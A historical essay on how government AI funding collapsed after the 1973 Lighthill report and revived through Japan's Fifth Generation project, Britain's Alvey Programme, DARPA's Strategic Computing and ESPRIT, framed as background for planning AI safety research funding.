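# How government programmes revived AI funding in the 1980s, and how AI safety research could prepare for a similar revival

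## The funding cuts of the 1970s and the three programmes that followed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build systems for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, reasoning, learning and solving problems. Governments provided most of the field's funding in its first decades, but unevenly. In the early 1970s, funders in Britain and the United States lost confidence in AI and cut or redirected their support. Researchers later used the term "AI winter" for a period of years when both funding for AI research and confidence in it fall sharply.

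Government funding for AI revived between 1982 and 1984. In 1982, Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer for AI. Three other public programmes followed within two years: Britain's Alvey Programme, the US Defense Department's Strategic Computing programme, and the European Community's ESPRIT. Advocates of all three cited Japan's project, although Alvey and ESPRIT also had earlier origins. The episode is relevant to people who plan AI safety research (work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm), because they may one day have to sustain a field through a downturn and then expand it quickly.

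### AI research and its funders around 1970

In 1970, AI was a small, ambitious field. Its researchers wrote programs that proved theorems, played chess, answered typed questions about a table of coloured blocks, or steered a mechanical hand using a television camera. This work needed computers that were scarce and very expensive.

American AI began with private money, when the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, the scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's advanced research agency (DARPA, then called ARPA) opened an office for information processing. From then on DARPA supplied most of the country's AI funding. It concentrated the money on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT),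 Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon University) and Stanford, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) became a fourth centre in 1966. In the early years DARPA asked for little in return. For example, one MIT project on shared computing passed about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget to AI with few specific objectives.

Britain had nothing on this scale. The Science Research Council (SRC), which became the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC) in 1981, funded AI as part of its computer science budget, and the two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) draws on the Royal Society's archives to describe the Edinburgh department. Donald Michie became its director in 1966, and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory joined him from Cambridge a year later. By 1970 Gregory had left, and the remaining staff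 were quarrelling so badly over administrative duties and access to computers that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. Meanwhile, Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing the council for expensive American hardware. Edinburgh wanted a DEC-10, the machine most American AI researchers used.

### The Lighthill report

The council already doubted that British AI was delivering what its researchers had promised. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, and he had no background in AI. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described his task as reporting how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading, conversation and correspondence. He finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey early in 1973 with comments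 by four other scientists.

Lighthill sorted AI research by its motives. Category A, "Advanced Automation", covered work meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, recognising speech or working out the structure of a chemical compound. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, which served psychology and neurobiology. Category B sat between the two, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" broadly, for any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so a program that conversed about toy blocks counted. Because he thought automation and brain modelling had little in common, the failure of category B would leave no single field called AI for a council to fund.

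He judged that it had failed. Automation and brain modelling had produced respectable results, but far fewer than researchers in those fields had expected around 1960. Machine translation had received enormous sums and produced little. He found discouragement about robot building almost everywhere, yet some scientists were still sending him optimistic predictions, including that machines would exceed human intelligence by the year 2000.

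Lighthill's one general technical argument concerned what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by search must choose among alternatives at each step. With *n* alternatives per step and *r* steps, there are *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible paths. Ten alternatives over eight steps make 100 million paths, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Faster machines would therefore not be enough to make general-purpose programs work. Lighthill observed that programs did work when people built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Chess programs played about as well as an English county club player because people had worked out rules for them to score positions. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that could infer molecular structures from laboratory measurements because its makers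 had studied the chemistry closely.

Lighthill expected AI to split within 25 years, with some of its useful parts joining engineering and others joining psychology and biology. He made no costed recommendations and left decisions on individual projects to the council's committees.

The published comments were divided. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, accepted the three categories but thought that B should stand for "basic" research. In his reply, reproduced in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online copy of the 1973 volume, he argued that this work had its own aim, which was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He said it had also produced tools for the other two categories, above all the list-processing languages in which most AI programs were written. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years,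 and that finding ways around it was the point of their work. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. So did Longuet-Higgins, who valued AI mainly for what it could teach about the mind. Michie defended the Edinburgh work and asked for more money for computers.

The council stopped treating AI as a field to build up, though it did not announce an end to AI research. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and at the council itself. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major effort came only in September 1982, at a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS), the label under which the Alvey Programme later funded AI. Bushell goes further, writing that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. Neither account gives grant totals, so the size of the British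 cut remains unclear.

### How far one report was to blame

In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's and Michie's papers to revise the first half of the usual story, in which an outsider wrote a hostile report and British AI collapsed. He found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than the council claimed. Bushell connects this with the council's worry about the price of American computers. Agar also traces Lighthill's verdict to his career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. On that view, a general science of intelligence tied to no application was bound to look weak, whatever its results in 1972. Agar's notes add that Michie himself had divided the field in almost the same way for the council in the mid-1960s, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between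 them, and that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from this, directly or indirectly.

These findings suggest that the council was already uneasy about AI and its costs, and that it obtained from Lighthill the grounds for holding back funding. If so, the council is as much to blame as Lighthill. But the findings are more about why the report came about than about its effects, and they do not show that it made little difference.

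In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Martin Lam suggests how Lighthill's report could have had a large effect. Lam, a former civil servant, had sat on an official research board and compared the experience with jury service. Members of both bodies were well-meaning but often had no view of their own, so one firmly stated opinion could decide the outcome. Lam thought that most people in British science never read the report but knew it was unfavourable, and that this reputation turned a hesitant establishment against AI. His account is an insider's analogy, not documentary proof, but it is consistent with the fact that the report recommended no cuts and yet was followed by a decade of scarce funding. Lam believed that Lighthill had been right more often than wrong.

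Lighthill never accepted that he had done harm. In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, he claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but he had an interest in defending the report. A month earlier, Needham, who had sided with him in 1973, and another Cambridge scientist had recommended a significant upgrade to Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

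### The American cuts

In the United States, the conditions attached to AI funding changed more than the total amount. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to research of direct military use, and DARPA's managers began to ask for interim reports and tangible results. Lighthill's survey added to the pressure. The Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI work, and DARPA afterwards moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. The clearest cut was to speech research. DARPA had committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971 to programs that could understand continuous speech, with a second five years in prospect. One Carnegie Mellon system, HARPY, came close to the targets and may have passed them, but nobody had settled the details of the test at the start. Some of DARPA's managers concluded that the effort had failed, and the agency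 dropped the second phase. The cuts fell hardest on particular subjects and on SRI, which had specialised in them. The National Research Council finds that DARPA's AI money for the three largest university centres, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not "even diminish much".

### Two techniques that made AI look useful again

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as many if-then rules and applies them to a case. A medical rule might state that if a bacterium has a certain shape and the patient has certain symptoms, then a particular infection is likely. The forerunner was DENDRAL, begun in 1965. Its successor MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed between 1972 and 1980 to help doctors diagnose blood infections, kept the rules separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that applies them. A team could therefore build a new expert system by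 replacing the medical rules with rules about another subject. Carnegie Mellon researchers built an expert system for the Digital Equipment Corporation that worked out which components a customer's computer needed. By the early 1980s companies saw expert systems as a way to keep the knowledge of skilled staff who were about to retire. The approach rested on a point Lighthill had made against general-purpose AI, that programs succeed when they contain detailed knowledge of a narrow field.

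Logic programming grew out of theorem proving, a subject that had disappointed James Lighthill. Instead of spelling out the steps a computer should take, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by searching for a proof. For example, if the system is told that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carol's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out who Carol's grandparent is without being told how to search. Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille produced the first widely used logic programming language, Prolog, in the early 1970s, building on ideas that Robert Kowalski was developing at Edinburgh. Prolog made it easy to write the kind of rules that expert systems needed. Japan's planners made logic programming the foundation of the Fifth Generation project.

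### The four programmes compared

Lam credited the British comeback of the early 1980s mainly to that project. The new sums were large for the field. According to the National Research Council, US federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

The budgets in the table are not directly comparable. Alvey and ESPRIT also funded microchips, software engineering and other computing research, so AI received only part of each total. Both programmes required firms to pay part of the cost, whereas DARPA paid its contractors outright. Sources also differ on dates, especially for Alvey. The British government approved Alvey in 1983, the first projects started in 1984, and the last work ended around 1990, so its reported length depends on which event a writer counts from. The ESPRIT row covers only the programme's first phase.

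| Programme | Dates | Sponsor | Budget | Share paid by industry | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project | 1982 to 1992 | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | A little over ¥50 billion | Little or none in cash; firms lent researchers | Parallel computers for logic programming and AI |
| Alvey Programme | Approved 1983; projects from 1984; last work around 1990 | Department of Trade and Industry, Ministry of Defence, SERC | £350 million | About £150 million, or 43% | Joint research by firms and universities to strengthen Britain's information technology industry |
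| Strategic Computing | 1983 to 1993 | DARPA | About $1 billion | No required share; some 60% of the funds went to industry | Machine intelligence and faster computers, demonstrated in a pilot's assistant, a driverless land vehicle and a naval battle management system |
| ESPRIT, first phase | Adopted February 1984; ran to 1988 | European Community | About 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) | Half | Shared research, at a stage before products, to make European firms competitive in information technology |

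## Japan's Fifth Generation project and why it alarmed other governments

At a conference in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981, Japanese computer scientists presented a plan to build a new kind of computer for AI within about ten years. Their sponsor was the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's industrial policy and had spent two decades helping the country's computer makers catch up with IBM. The plan surprised the overseas specialists and government delegations who attended, because Japan had a reputation for improving other countries' inventions and because many Western funders had lost confidence in AI.

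### What Japan announced

Koichi Furukawa, one of the planners, later wrote an account of the project, which Kahaner (1993) reproduced for American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. A committee of roughly a hundred people began work in 1979 and held well over a hundred meetings. It considered several kinds of machine, including supercomputers for scientific calculation, and by the end of 1980 had chosen computers for "knowledge information processing", which in practice meant AI. Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo chaired the conference's programme committee and gave the keynote speech. The speech, a preliminary report on the project, opens his proceedings volume, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*.

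Engineers had defined earlier generations of computers by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips with very many components (very-large-scale integration, or VLSI). The Japanese planners defined the fifth generation by what the machines would do. Tim Ray, who studied the project from Tokyo, wrote in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (1993) that the machines were meant to understand spoken instructions, imitate human reasoning and explain how they reached their conclusions. Moto-oka went further and wrote that their intelligence would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being".

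The technical plan combined parallel hardware with logic programming. Nearly all computers of the time had one processor that carried out instructions one after another, but the planners wanted a thousand processors working at once. Such machines are hard to program because someone has to divide each task into pieces that can run at the same time. A logic program doesn't have to specify the order in which its rules are used, so different processors can, in principle, apply different rules simultaneously. If Ann has two children and the question is who her grandchildren are, one processor can look up the first child's children while another looks up the second's. The planners therefore wanted engineers to design processors that ran a logic programming language directly, and programmers to write all the software in that language.

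The committee set its speed target in logical inferences per second, an inference being roughly one application of a rule. The final prototype was to reach between 100 million and one billion. The project's first single-processor machine, due in December 1983, had a target of 30,000, according to Gaines's 1984 survey, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. The plan thus called for machines to become between 3,000 and 33,000 times faster. Even the larger gain would not have overcome the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. With ten alternatives at each step, a search could look only four steps further ahead, so the machines would still depend on stored human knowledge.

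### The institute and its budget

The schedule allowed three years for basic technology, four for building the parts of the system and three for a complete prototype. In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the work, under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory. Eight companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent it researchers. ICOT started with about 40 researchers, all under 35 and on loan for three years, and had about 100 by the end of 1990. In most of MITI's earlier computer projects, the firms divided the tasks and worked on their own premises. Ray thinks they accepted a shared laboratory this time because the research was too far from any product to expose their commercial secrets.

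MITI negotiated the project's budget with the Ministry of Finance each year instead of fixing it for the full ten years. Funding grew from about ¥8 billion for the first three years to ¥22 billion for the next four. Another ¥21 billion covered 1989 to 1991, and an extra year for evaluation and improvement cost ¥3.6 billion. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the total at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The government paid all of it. MITI had expected companies to match its spending, but they contributed only researchers, whose costs the government covered. American readers had a much larger figure in mind. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described a project that was meant to cost several billion dollars.

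Japanese and foreign observers also understood the project's purpose differently. Furukawa described a deliberate move from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to world science. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, maintained that industrial competitiveness had never been the goal. That claim was convenient, since the project had by then produced little of commercial value, but earlier evidence supports part of it. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist, wrote a report on ICOT in 1982. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, quoted it and recalled that the project was expected to raise Japan's prestige and answer the charge that the country only exploited imported knowledge. The planners also had commercial hopes and, according to Ray, expected the new computers to make office workers and programmers more productive.

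### Why the plan was believed

MITI had been organising joint research by rival computer firms since 1962, with uneven results. The first project aimed to match an IBM machine, but IBM replaced the machine before the project was finished. The projects of the 1970s went better. One that ran from 1972 to 1976 helped Japanese firms match the performance of IBM's main range at prices 15 to 20 per cent lower.

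The VLSI project followed, from 1976 to 1980. It cost ¥72 billion, more than the entire Fifth Generation project eventually would, and the government paid ¥30 billion of that. The project produced more than 1,000 patents, and by its end Japanese firms were among the world leaders in making advanced chips. Their share of the world semiconductor market kept growing. To many Western officials, MITI seemed to have discovered that competitors could become stronger by doing research together, and it was now about to apply the same method to AI.

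Ray argues that Western governments overestimated the method. The VLSI project's shared laboratory did only a minor part of the research, and most of the work took place in laboratories the companies controlled. Fewer than a fifth of the patents had joint owners. Ray also quotes the political scientist Daniel Okimoto, who thought the firms would probably have made the same advances anyway and that the project mainly made them happen sooner. More importantly for the Fifth Generation, the chip makers had known what to aim for because they were following American firms, and each company could use the results in its own products. ICOT was attempting something nobody had done and no company was waiting to sell. Success with chips was therefore weak evidence that MITI could succeed with AI.

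Some of the alarm came from confusing the Fifth Generation with another MITI project, an eight-year programme started in January 1982 to build a very fast supercomputer for scientific calculation. That programme directly challenged American manufacturers such as Cray. Gaines complained that much of the press treated the two projects as one. This made the Fifth Generation look like an immediate threat to an existing American market, although almost no market yet existed for the machines ICOT wanted to build.

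In Gaines's account, Japan's choice of subject "overnight legitimated" research on AI and on making computers easier to use. Researchers neglected by their own governments could now point to a successful industrial country that had made their field a national priority. They had good reason to take the plan seriously and to want their governments to do the same.

### The invitation to foreign researchers

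MITI invited foreign organisations to take part. Britain was already looking for industrial links with Japan, and its only large computer manufacturer, ICL, had an agreement with Fujitsu. But in discussions before the conference, British officials found that Japan considered itself self-sufficient in hardware and was more interested in Britain's academic expertise, particularly in AI. Ray repeats a remark attributed to Donald Michie, the former head of the Edinburgh department, that working with Japan would be like "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner". Many people in British universities, industry and government also feared that knowledge would flow only one way, and they began discussing how Britain could copy the Japanese effort.

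No foreign organisation joined the project. The fear had some basis, since logic programming came from Marseille and Edinburgh, and ICOT's later programming language drew on work by Shapiro and by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in Britain. But ICOT also published its research, held international conferences and received foreign visitors. The *ICOT Evaluation Report*, by a Stanford researcher who worked there full-time in 1988, ranked its research environment with those of IBM and SRI.

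Philip Treleaven of University College London, who gave an invited lecture at the 1981 conference, recalled the government delegations concluding that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he credited the conference with bringing about both Alvey and ESPRIT. This overstates the conference's part, since both programmes had earlier origins, but it shows how strongly the conference impressed someone who attended.

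### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book

Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford group that had pioneered expert systems, had also lectured in Tokyo and knew the Japanese researchers well. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They predicted that computers built around stored knowledge would dominate the industry by the 1990s, and warned that the United States would fall behind unless it organised a comparable national effort. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), an extract printed in a computer magazine, opens with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on the value of knowledge in war. Feigenbaum was an expert on the subject, but his own branch of AI stood to gain most from the effort he recommended.

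The book brought the argument to people who did not read computing journals. In the New York Times, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) wrote that the book "points with a trembling finger" at Japan's commitment. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* framed the subject as a contest between Japan and the United States for dominance in information technology. By then, DARPA was citing the Japanese challenge to argue for new funding.

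The most detailed contemporary criticism came from John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. He made it in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written for the American magazine *Reason*. McCarthy thought ICOT would probably succeed in building parallel machines for logic programs, which he called a straightforward engineering task. He doubted that it could give them common sense in ten years, because this needed "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". His own research was on common sense, and when he visited ICOT and asked who was working on it, he was told that nobody was. He also thought that three-year loans of company engineers were a poor way to study such a problem.

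McCarthy mocked the idea that "only one computer industry can survive, theirs or ours". He suggested that Japan's announcement had come when Western countries were ready for a new scare, with productivity stagnating and Japan ahead in cars. He did not oppose more funding for AI. But he argued that if the field depended on new ideas, the government should fund researchers' own proposals, since under a single national plan the money might go to whoever had the best political skills. Researchers had oversold AI in the 1960s and suffered for it in the 1970s, and in 1984 Gaines wondered whether the same was about to happen again.

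### What the project delivered

ICOT met its targets for the first three years, then ran into difficulties. Prolog, the language it had started with, had no built-in way to run many processes at once. Kazunori Ueda designed a replacement, Guarded Horn Clauses, in which each process tests the rules that might apply, commits to one that passes and drops the others. This made parallel programs much easier to run, but it lost the automatic search through alternatives that made Prolog attractive for AI. Furukawa still considered the new language the project's most important achievement. ICOT also built a complete operating system and wrote experimental programs to prove theorems, reason about law and analyse genetic data.

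The hardware fell well short of the promised thousand processors. According to Ray, the largest machines shown at the June 1992 conference that marked the end of the ten years had 256 processors each. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, lists one model with 512. ICOT also did not produce a machine that could hold a conversation and reason like a person. According to a Nature article cited by Ray, other kinds of parallel computer, and neural networks, had looked more promising by the mid-1980s, but MITI could not change course because it had promised the Ministry of Finance a thousand processors. NEC left its logo off the equipment it supplied for the exhibition.

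Foreign specialists at an evaluation workshop that month judged the project more favourably, particularly its software. But Shapiro, who took part, called the event "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" to persuade MITI to keep ICOT open, and most of the speakers were logic programmers themselves. Even they generally thought the hardware was less important than the software, and they agreed that the software had reached few people because it ran only on ICOT's own machines. MITI paid for two more years' work, largely to move the software to ordinary computers.

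None of this could have influenced the foreign programmes. ICOT was still in its first stage, with a few dozen researchers and no parallel machine, when the European Community adopted ESPRIT, the last of the three. Alvey and the first phase of ESPRIT were over by the time ICOT exhibited its parallel computers in 1992.

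## How a British budget dispute became the Alvey Programme

British AI researchers were already asking for their own programme before the Tokyo conference. During 1981 Donald Michie of Edinburgh and Robert Kowalski, by then at Imperial College London, lobbied SERC for special AI funding under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS). In August, two months before the conference, they met Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired SERC's Information Engineering Committee, and John Taylor of the Ministry of Defence, who chaired its computer science sub-committee. About half the members of such committees came from industry, so AI researchers who lobbied SERC also made contacts in the companies and departments that would later pay for the Alvey Programme.

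### The dispute at SERC

In September 1981 SERC's Engineering Board held its annual "forward look" to plan spending for the next five years. The chairman of each subject committee argued for his own field, and a few independent members decided between the fields. That year the independents thought microelectronics had benefited well from an earlier initiative. The resulting plan cut SERC's spending on microelectronics research by 25 per cent over five years. Clarke set out to reverse the decision, working with David Thomas of SERC's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory.

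Accounts differ on which field lost the money. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994), a thesis on British policy towards ESPRIT, describes a large cut to IKBS funding in the same forward look. Ringrose relied on a later review of the IKBS programme, whereas the claim that microelectronics lost the money comes from people close to the dispute. Both accounts may be right, because Clarke's committee was responsible for both fields. But if the cut fell mainly on microelectronics, the revival of British AI began partly as a way to defend that field's budget.

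Clarke's committee tried several times to get the cut reversed, but failed. SERC eventually agreed that the committee could have more money if the council could obtain it from the Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which advised on how to divide the government's science budget. Asking for the old budget back would not be enough to persuade the board, so the committee needed a national initiative. Thomas already had one in mind. Earlier in 1981 he had told a press seminar that success in information technology might depend on national and international programmes with very large numbers of staff working together. ESPRIT, which European companies were then planning with the European Commission, offered a model. Clarke and Thomas therefore proposed a programme much larger than the funding they had lost.

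Japan's invitation to the Tokyo conference reached the Department of Industry in the same month as the forward look. Reay Atkinson, who ran the department's information technology division, led a team of six to Tokyo. It included Roger Needham, the Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and Mike Rogers of Bristol, who had held Clarke's post at SERC. According to Ringrose, Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, had sent them mainly to look for joint ventures between British and Japanese firms. Atkinson told Ringrose they came home "deeply shaken" by how advanced Japanese computing was. They now wanted a British programme that would bring government, universities and industry together.

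### The Abingdon workshop

In November 1981 Clarke wrote to Atkinson suggesting that the Department of Industry hold a workshop to plan a national programme. That month Thomas and Brian Oakley, SERC's secretary, also visited Atkinson, hoping for an invitation to the meeting at which the Tokyo team would report to industry. Atkinson admitted that his department lacked the resources to organise Clarke's workshop, and Oakley quickly offered SERC as the host. As a result, people who had been fighting a cut at SERC drafted the first British response to Japan.

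After several one-day meetings, Clarke chaired the main four-day workshop, which began on 4 January 1982 at Cosener's House in Abingdon. The whole Tokyo team came, and most of the others worked for universities, government departments or SERC. The participants recommended spending £250 million over five years, on top of existing commitments, on a programme with IKBS as its single focus. They thought Britain had already lost the competition in standard chips and home electronics, but that IKBS offered a chance to compete in a kind of computing IBM did not yet dominate. The programme would also develop the chips, software and new computer designs that AI would need.

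Although AI supplied the programme's purpose, the workshop's budget allocated the largest share of the money to microelectronics. Chips and the software for designing them would receive £110 million, or 44 per cent of the total. IKBS research and demonstration projects would receive £60 million, just under a quarter.

The participants also wanted the government to pay the full cost of long-range research, and thought Britain should organise its own companies and universities before considering joint work with Japan or the European Community. They acknowledged that industry had hardly taken part and would have to be consulted before anyone could claim a national consensus.

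### The Alvey Committee

The Tokyo team reported to industry on 29 and 30 January 1982 at a hotel near Lord's cricket ground in London. Chairmen and directors of companies that made chips, computers, software, telecommunications equipment and military electronics attended, with no journalists present. The leaders of the major British firms in these industries had never met as a group before. Baker told them that no company could afford the work alone and that government laboratories could not do it for them.

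The firms agreed that Britain needed a programme but did not accept the Abingdon plan. According to Ringrose, this was because they had played no part in designing it. They asked for a committee of inquiry. Derek Roberts of GEC and John Pickin of Ferranti were among those who suggested John Alvey as chairman. Alvey was director of technology at British Telecom, but the defence electronics companies knew him from his earlier career at the Ministry of Defence, where he had worked on buying equipment. Baker appointed him, and the committee started work in April.

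The committee had twelve members, at least seven of whom had served together on SERC committees. At the first meeting somebody pointed out that the universities, which would do much of the research, had no representative, and Needham joined the next day. Oakley, also a member, told Ringrose that there had been a "revolt against academics". Academic representation mattered for AI because most AI researchers worked in universities, while GEC, Plessey and the computer manufacturer ICL had seats on the committee and staff in its working group.

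Alvey wanted to begin by asking what the market needed. He recalled arguing for a business case for about an hour at the first meeting and then giving up, according to *The Alvey Programme* (Ostler, 1990), a review of an insider history by Oakley and the journalist Kenneth Owen. The members decided to plan around "enabling technologies", meaning techniques that many later products would use. They chose four from the Abingdon plan: VLSI chips, software engineering, IKBS and the man-machine interface (how people and computers communicate).

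The committee then disagreed over how to divide the money between chips and software. Roberts spoke for the chip makers, and Philip Hughes of the software company Logica led those who thought software mattered more. The chip makers had an early advantage because they could adapt a plan they had helped write for ESPRIT. The Ministry of Defence had been considering a chip programme that it would fund entirely itself, but now agreed to bring that work into the national programme. Neither side persuaded the other, so the committee gave both more than the Abingdon workshop had proposed.

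| Field | Abingdon workshop, January 1982 (£ million) | Alvey Committee, September 1982 (£ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| VLSI | 65 | 90 |
| Computer-aided design of chips | 45 | 25 |
| IKBS research | 30 | 26 |
| Demonstration projects | 30 (IKBS only) | 58 (all fields) |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 |
| Man-machine interface | 5 | 44 |
| Communications | 8 | 19 |
| Distributed computing | 10 | No separate budget |
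| Education | No separate budget | 20 |
| Help with getting chips made | 2 | No separate budget |
| Project management | 25 | No separate budget |
| Total | 250 | 352 |

The total rose by about £100 million, but the budget for IKBS research fell by £4 million, from 12 per cent of the total to a little over 7 per cent. IKBS also lost its claim to the whole budget for demonstration projects, which now had to show the results of all the technologies. A member of the Abingdon group later complained that the chip makers had played too large a part in the committee, and that the idea of letting AI determine what the other fields should work on had disappeared.

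But the budget for chips, including design software, rose only from £110 million to £115 million, and its share fell from 44 to 33 per cent. The biggest increases went to software engineering and the man-machine interface. As Ostler explains, the latter was a mix of subjects that included speech and image processing. Both had long been part of AI research. So although AI was no longer the purpose of the programme, it probably lost less money than the IKBS budget alone would suggest.

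The committee received what it called "substantive inputs" from 115 organisations, 50 of them universities, colleges, polytechnics or their computer centres. People involved later gave the impression that the plan would have been much the same without these submissions. Committee members and their working groups had written all the proposals, mostly from plans they already had.

The committee also rejected a single laboratory like ICOT. One member thought that companies would refuse to use technology developed elsewhere. Instead, firms and universities would form partnerships and do the research on their own premises, and a small directorate in the Department of Industry would choose the projects. The committee argued that rivals could cooperate more easily when the work was far from a product, but it never said exactly how far. Officials and firms soon called such work "pre-competitive"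 research, though the term had no agreed definition.

Baker had asked for the report by midsummer so that ministers could decide well before an election. Alvey delivered it in September 1982.

### Why the programme used the name IKBS

In a 1990 reply to Lam's article on the Lighthill report, Michie claimed that officials and their academic advisers from outside AI had coined the name IKBS to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Lighthill's report had left them willing to support useful computing and the study of the brain, but nervous about a field that connected the two. Under the new name, they could fund much of the same research without defending the field Lighthill had condemned.

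Michie objected because he thought the name affected which research the programme would support. Applicants working on planning or search could point to similar methods in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations efficiently. Those in logic programming could present their work as computer science. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, was harder to fit under the new name because it drew on the link between computing and psychology that Lighthill had wanted to break.

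Michie gave expert systems as an example of the harm. Their makers usually interviewed a specialist and wrote down the rules the specialist described. But psychologists knew that people often lose the ability to describe a skill as it becomes automatic, so rules collected this way could be incomplete or misleading. Michie preferred to give a program records of the specialist's decisions and let it work out rules that would produce them. He cited an expert system at Siemens with more than 30,000 rules, which he said its makers could not feasibly have built from interviews. In Britain, he wrote, private firms and individuals had kept some of this work going without government money.

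Michie had a personal stake in his criticism, since he had worked on machine learning for years and the approach he criticised competed with his own. He was cautious about the motive, writing only that the name was "a device, it may be" for funding research that officials could not otherwise defend. He had also lobbied in 1981 for what became the IKBS programme.

The parliamentary record partly supports his account. In Hansard (1983), the official record of debates, the government's statement approving the programme lists IKBS among its four technologies and does not mention AI. Lord Flowers, who had asked Lighthill for his report a decade earlier, told the House of Lords that IKBS was the next big step in data processing, according to Hansard (1984). The new name may have made it easier for him to support research that his own council had stopped expanding. But in the same debate the Earl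 of Bessborough still used the old name, referring to the "artificial intelligence department" at Edinburgh, which had joined one of the first demonstration projects.

### How ministers came to approve it

Margaret Thatcher's government had promised to reduce state involvement in industry, but the Department of Industry continued to support firms, and in 1981 the government rescued ICL from near collapse. A large new programme was still hard to propose. Keith Joseph, the industry secretary until September 1981, accepted that the state might pay for basic research, but thought that companies should pay for research on their own products.

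The officials Ringrose interviewed described how they worked around this. If the government supported only basic research, the Department of Education and Science would control the money. The officials therefore argued that industry also needed to do basic research and could not be left to fund it alone. Each company would have to pay half the cost and work with another company or a university, so that ministers would not be subsidising a single firm. Oscar Roith, one of the officials, called the argument for pre-competitive research "an ingenious solution to convince non-interventionist Ministers".

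Ringrose was testing a theory that officials shape policy to enlarge their own budgets, and she interviewed the officials involved about ten years after the events. They may have remembered the plan as neater than it was. Other participants recalled that the Department of Industry had proposed paying 90 per cent of some companies' costs. It is difficult to see why the department would have done so if its officials had already concluded that ministers would accept half at most.

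The Alvey Committee recommended that the government pay the full cost of university research and half the cost of most industrial research. It would pay 90 per cent of a company's costs only when the company had to make its results widely available. The higher rate was partly meant for small software companies, which had little capital and might not be able to afford half. On average the government would have paid about 60 per cent of industry's costs and two-thirds of the cost of the whole programme.

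The report then went to the Cabinet Office, where some officials considered it amateurish. It contained no cost-benefit analysis, and its aim of mobilising Britain's technical strengths was too vague to test. The officials could not judge the choice of technologies, and no outside group had offered a rival plan, so they concentrated on matters they understood, especially collaboration, money and management. Treasury officials sometimes tested such proposals by replacing the name of the technology with "red jelly". If the argument still made sense, the department had not explained why this technology deserved money more than any other. The Alvey proposal apparently passed this test.

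Thatcher doubted whether British companies would cooperate as Japanese ones seemed to. She telephoned Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, to ask whether his company would lend staff to the programme, and one of his managers persuaded him to say yes. She also took advice from a panel drawn mostly from smaller firms, but according to Ringrose, Baker chaired the panel and could be sure of its support.

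The Department of Industry sent well over a hundred copies of the report to companies, and nearly all the replies were favourable. The Confederation of British Industry, which usually opposed higher public spending, named Alvey as an exception in its submission before the 1983 Budget. Patrick Jenkin, by then the industry secretary, used this support to argue for the programme in Cabinet.

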